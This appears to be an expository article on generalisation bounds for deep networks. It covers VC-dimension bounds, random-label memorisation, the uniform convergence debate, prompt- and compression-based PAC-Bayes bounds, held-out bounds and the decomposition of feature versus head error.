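ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 25.6 million weights and 50 layers. The VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers can be of order WL log W, which is about 3 × 10¹⁰ here with base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, about 1/25,000 of that number. With so few examples, Sauer's lemma does not limit the number of labelings, and the first term of the VC bound stays at 1.18. Reducing it to 0.30 would take about 4 trillion images. The bound is useless when training chooses both the feature map and the head, even for a two-label task such as "dog" or "no dog".

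A better proof would not help much, because a bound that depends only on the number of weights W and the number of layers L must also cover networks very different from ResNet-50. One is the digit-reading network of Bartlett and colleagues, whose inputs would have about 24 million coordinates at the same size. With 48 layers, 25.6 million weights and 13 binary digits read at a time, this ReLU network shatters about 2.8 billion points, over 2,000 times the number of ImageNet images.

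The VC bound can be nearly tight for a class and very loose for one network in it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) similarly notes that learning a class under every distribution requires uniform convergence, but uniform convergence may still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution. Comparing the VC bound with ResNet-50's test error tests whether the size of the class explains this network's accuracy, not whether the theorem is correct.

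### Networks that fit random labels

Perhaps training only reaches a simple part of the class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing every training label with a random one and retraining with the same settings. The accuracies below are for training without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout.

| Network and dataset | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
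|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

For the small Inception network, the gap is 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. Both cases use the same class, photographs and training method, so any valid bound that depends only on these must be at least 90 points for both. The VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the whole class therefore can't explain the 14-point gap. Neither can uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one example can change the predictions, whatever the labels are.

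The result also gives a rough estimate of the VC dimension. If a class can fit random binary labels more than half the time, it produces more than half of all 2ⁿ labelings, so by Sauer's lemma it must shatter at least n/2 points. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the VC dimension is therefore at least 25,000, which makes the VC bound at least 1.3.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the "effective" class can't be simple. Random labels force the test error to be high. If the effective class were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small, so the training error would also be high. But the training error was close to zero.

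Explicit regularisation does not account for the difference either. With dropout and weight decay, Inception v3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. On the true labels, turning off all regularisation lowered its test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. In one exception, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

Memorising a sample does not take a large network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates. The network projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, and each ReLU has its bend just before one of the projected points. Only the first unit is active on the first point, so its output weight sets that label. The second unit's output weight sets the second label without changing the first, and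 so on. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as any CIFAR-10 network in the table has.

Linear heads on frozen self-supervised features, by contrast, fitted few of the random labels in the experiments of Bansal and colleagues.

### The dispute over uniform convergence

The random-label results don't rule out bounds that use the trained weights, since those weights may be larger after training on random labels. But Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can grow with more training data even as the test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on n examples from MNIST, for different values of n, stopping when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the weight norms grew with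 n, and two leading norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data would reduce the error by a factor of 3.3 and increase the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6. The networks were trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

They then asked whether any uniform convergence bound could work, however carefully we choose the class. The smallest useful class contains only the classifiers that the algorithm returns on typical samples. They gave an example of a linear classifier for which even this class is too large for such a bound to work.

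Each input has two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part consists of d independent normal variables with variance 32/d. Training takes one gradient step from zero, so the weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Multiplying the classifier's score by the correct label then gives

- about 4 on a new input, where the signal contributes 4 and the noise almost nothing, because independent noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular
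- about 36 on a training input, because the weights contain that input's own noise vector, which adds 32
- about −28 on a training input with its noise reversed, because the 32 now counts against the label.

With n = 10,000 and d = 10 million, the classifier has zero training error and a population error of about 0.00004, but it misclassifies every example in the reversed sample.

The reversed sample is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may exclude some unlucky samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If it excludes at most a quarter of all samples, both the original sample and its reversal remain at least half the time. The bound must then cover a classifier whose population error is near 0 but whose error on an allowed sample is 1, so the bound is close to 1.

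Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

One weakness of the argument is that the classifier does worse on the reversed sample than on the population, which is the opposite of overfitting. The argument therefore applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between the two errors in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that the existing techniques are all two-sided in effect and would be hard to make one-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats this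 reservation.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2019) apply uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate, because the learned predictor may not belong to any suitable class. The learned predictor's generalisation gap is the sum of three terms: the surrogate's gap, the learned predictor's population error minus the surrogate's, and the surrogate's training error minus the learned predictor's. Uniform convergence controls the first term, but the other two need separate arguments. For linear regression with more weights than examples, their surrogate is the predictor the same method would have learned from noiseless labels.

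Another reply changes what the bound has to cover. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, consider only predictors that fit the actual sample perfectly. A pairing like the one with the reversed sample no longer counts, because the classifier does not fit that sample. For linear regression on normally distributed inputs, they prove that every perfect fit with weights of length at most B has a population squared error of at most about

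B²T/n,

where T is the average squared length of an input. If the inputs spread over many more than n directions, the shortest perfect fit has length at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T), where w* is the true weight vector and σ² is the variance of the label noise. Substituting this for B gives

(σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))².

With σ = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1, T = 100 and n = 10,000, the bound is 1.21, and no predictor can have an error below 1. Uniform convergence can therefore explain why fitting noisy labels perfectly does little harm, at least in this linear model. Neither reply proves anything similar for a trained deep network.

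Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, analyse a single training run rather than a class of functions. They separate the directions in which training changes the network's outputs from a "reservoir" of directions in which it does not, and prove that error left in the reservoir never affects a test prediction. For squared loss, a linear map determines the changes in the test predictions from the changes in the training predictions. In one experiment, the predicted and actual test changes had a correlation of 0.991. But the linear map depends on the whole run, so it can't give a guarantee before training from the sizes of the feature map and the head.

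### Choosing a text prompt as the head

Bounds become informative when there are few heads to choose from. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. To classify photographs, we write a prompt for each class, such as "This is a dog", and pick the class whose text vector has the largest inner product with the image vector. The image network is a frozen feature map and the text vectors form a linear head, so the choice is limited to heads that some text can produce.

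Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, bound the error of such classifiers. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, so with K classes and ℓ tokens per prompt there are 49,408^(ℓK) possible heads. The bound for a finite class limits the gap to

√((ℓK ln 49,408 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

For ImageNet with ten tokens per class, this is 0.21.

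Most of these prompts are gibberish, so we can improve the bound by weighting the prompts unequally. Before seeing the data, we give each head g a probability P(g), with the probabilities adding up to at most 1, and allow the bound for g to fail with probability δP(g). The total failure probability is still at most δ, and ln(1/P(g)) replaces the logarithm of the number of heads. Akinwande and colleagues take the probabilities from a language model, LLaMA-7B. Their ImageNet bound is then about 15 nats per class, compared with 108 when all ten-token texts have equal probability.

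The table gives their results with CLIP's larger image network. A greedy search over tokens chose the prompts, except those for ImageNet, which people wrote.

| Dataset | Training error | Test error | Bound, equal counting | Bound, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
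| fMoW (satellite images) | 51.4% | 54.7% | 72.3% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

When Akinwande and colleagues randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels, training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, so the search could not memorise them.

A classifier with a lower bound can still have a higher test error. With 20 examples per class on CIFAR-10, the prompts had a bound of 63.4% and a test error of 13.8%, while an ordinary linear head on the same features had a bound of 259% and a test error of 3.8%.

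The guarantee also requires that CLIP's training data did not include the photographs used to choose the prompts. OpenAI has not published that data, so Akinwande and colleagues could not check this. The bound takes CLIP's features as given, so it does not explain why they suit so many tasks.

### Charging for the description of a network

The same rule applies to whole networks. If we can write a trained network as a file of b bits in a format fixed in advance, we can give it probability 2^(−b). Then ln(1/P) is b ln 2, however many weights the network has. PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this. They bound the average error of a random network drawn from a distribution Q, and replace ln(1/P) with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from the prior P, which measures how far training has moved Q from P.

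For a gap of at most 0.1 on ImageNet, the file can have only about 37,000 bits, or 4.6 kilobytes. ResNet-50's weights take up about 820 million bits at 32 bits each, so we would have to compress them about 22,000-fold without losing much accuracy.

Progress has been slow. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first informative PAC-Bayes bound for a neural network. Akinwande and colleagues list two compression bounds on ImageNet error, 96.5% from 2019 and 93.0% by Lotfi and colleagues from 2022. Lotfi and colleagues also reached 40.9% by using part of the training data to choose the prior. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies the network behind the 40.9% bound as MobileViT, and objects that most such bounds apply only to random or compressed networks, not to the network people use.

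*Position* (2025) argues that even a tight compression bound may not explain generalisation. The original network had almost no training error, but heavy compression raises it, so much of the bound may come from the quality of the compression scheme. In the paper's tests, the KL divergence also stayed nearly constant as the training set grew. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) replies that if large networks compress well, that is informative in itself, and that the compressed network is often one people would want to use. These points are compatible because the bound is a valid guarantee for the compressed network, but further evidence is needed to connect that guarantee to the original network.

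The best recent results of this kind are for language models. Storing each weight with fewer bits still gives a file that grows with the number of weights, at up to about 4 bits each. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training data instead. A student model proposes training samples from its own distribution, and a teacher model, which learns from real text, picks one. The file records only which proposals the teacher picks, which takes few bits if the two models nearly agree. Anyone with the file can repeat the student's training without the teacher.

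When the computing budget for training is split well between model size and data, the file that encodes the model takes about 1 bit per weight. At equal loss, larger models have shorter files. The resulting bounds are the best so far for models with billions of weights. Unlike the VC bound, which loosens with every added weight, they tighten as the models grow.

A fine-tuned network has an even shorter description. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) counts only the bits needed to describe the change from a pretrained checkpoint, so the pretrained weights, like frozen features, add nothing to the bound.

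### Bounds that use held-out examples

A held-out sample gives a much tighter guarantee than any of these bounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error of a finished classifier on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is within 0.6 percentage points of its population error with 95% confidence, provided nobody used those images to choose the classifier. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) notes that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for networks are much weaker than estimates from a test set.

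But a held-out sample does not explain the result. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) points out that a 1,000-bit and a million-bit adaptor with the same held-out error get the same guarantee. A bound that uses held-out labels therefore solves a different problem from one that uses only training data, and it is unfair to rank them against each other.

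The tightest recent bounds for image classifiers use held-out labels. With frozen DINOv2-L features and a nearest-neighbour head, *Escaping Parameter Space* obtains a bound of 23.1% on the ImageNet error, which is measured at 20.9%. For a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, its bounds are 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100.

The method for trained networks splits the data into five parts and trains an extra network without each part. The bound adds three quantities, each with an allowance for chance:

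- the error of a nearest-neighbour head on the extra network's features, measured on the part left out
- how often that head and the extra network disagree on the same part
- how often the extra network and the final network disagree on separate, unlabelled inputs.

We could replace the first two with the extra network's own error on the part left out, which would give a bound at least as tight, but the longer route shows whether the features or the last layer cause the error. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the features account for most of the bound, which is 8 points above the test error.

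### How much error comes from the features and how much from the head

Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, measured this division directly for 169 pretrained feature maps with linear heads on ImageNet. They compare four error rates, which normally increase in this order:

1. the training error of a supervised network with the same architecture
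2. the training error of a linear head on the self-supervised features
3. the error of such a head on photographs that the feature map saw in pretraining but the head did not
4. the ordinary test error, on photographs that neither has seen.

The first rate is the approximation error, due to the limits of the architecture. The increase from the first to the second is the usability error, which is large if a linear head cannot separate the classes using the features. The next increase is the head's generalisation error, and the last is the feature map's. If the four rates were 1%, 10%, 24% and 26%, these errors would be 1, 9, 14 and 2 percentage points.

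Usability was once the largest part, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019. Since then, the head's generalisation error has been the largest part, though it has also fallen. The approximation error was negligible, and the feature map's generalisation error stayed small throughout.

Judging by the number of weights, one would expect the opposite for the last two parts, because the feature map usually has far more weights than the head and both are trained on the same photographs. Dubois and colleagues call this result surprising and don't explain it. One difference is that only the head is trained on the labels. The head also has many weights, about 2 million with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, which is more than the number of ImageNet training images.

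Consistent with the VC bound, measurements showed that using more features generally raised the head's generalisation error, though it lowered the usability error. The head's generalisation error matters most when labels are scarce. With three labelled images per class, Dubois and colleagues could improve accuracy just by taking fewer features from the same network.

| Pretrained network | Features | Accuracy, all labels | Accuracy, three labels per class |
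|---|---|---|---|
| MUGS, ViT-S16 | 1,536 | 77.3% | 49.6% |
| MUGS, ViT-S16 | 384 | 77.0% | 57.9% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-H14 | 1,280 | 84.4% | 63.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-H14 | 1,024 | 84.3% | 65.5% |

Generalisation also depends on factors other than the number of features. Vision transformers had a lower head generalisation error than ResNets, and their usability was no worse. Larger projection heads, which are extra layers used only in pretraining, improved usability and often the head's generalisation.

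These comparisons are observational, since Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of the 169 networks themselves. Introducing the limitations in a different order would also divide the same test error differently among the four parts. The estimates require that the head's training photographs were also used for pretraining, so they do not cover a downloaded feature map applied to a new kind of image.
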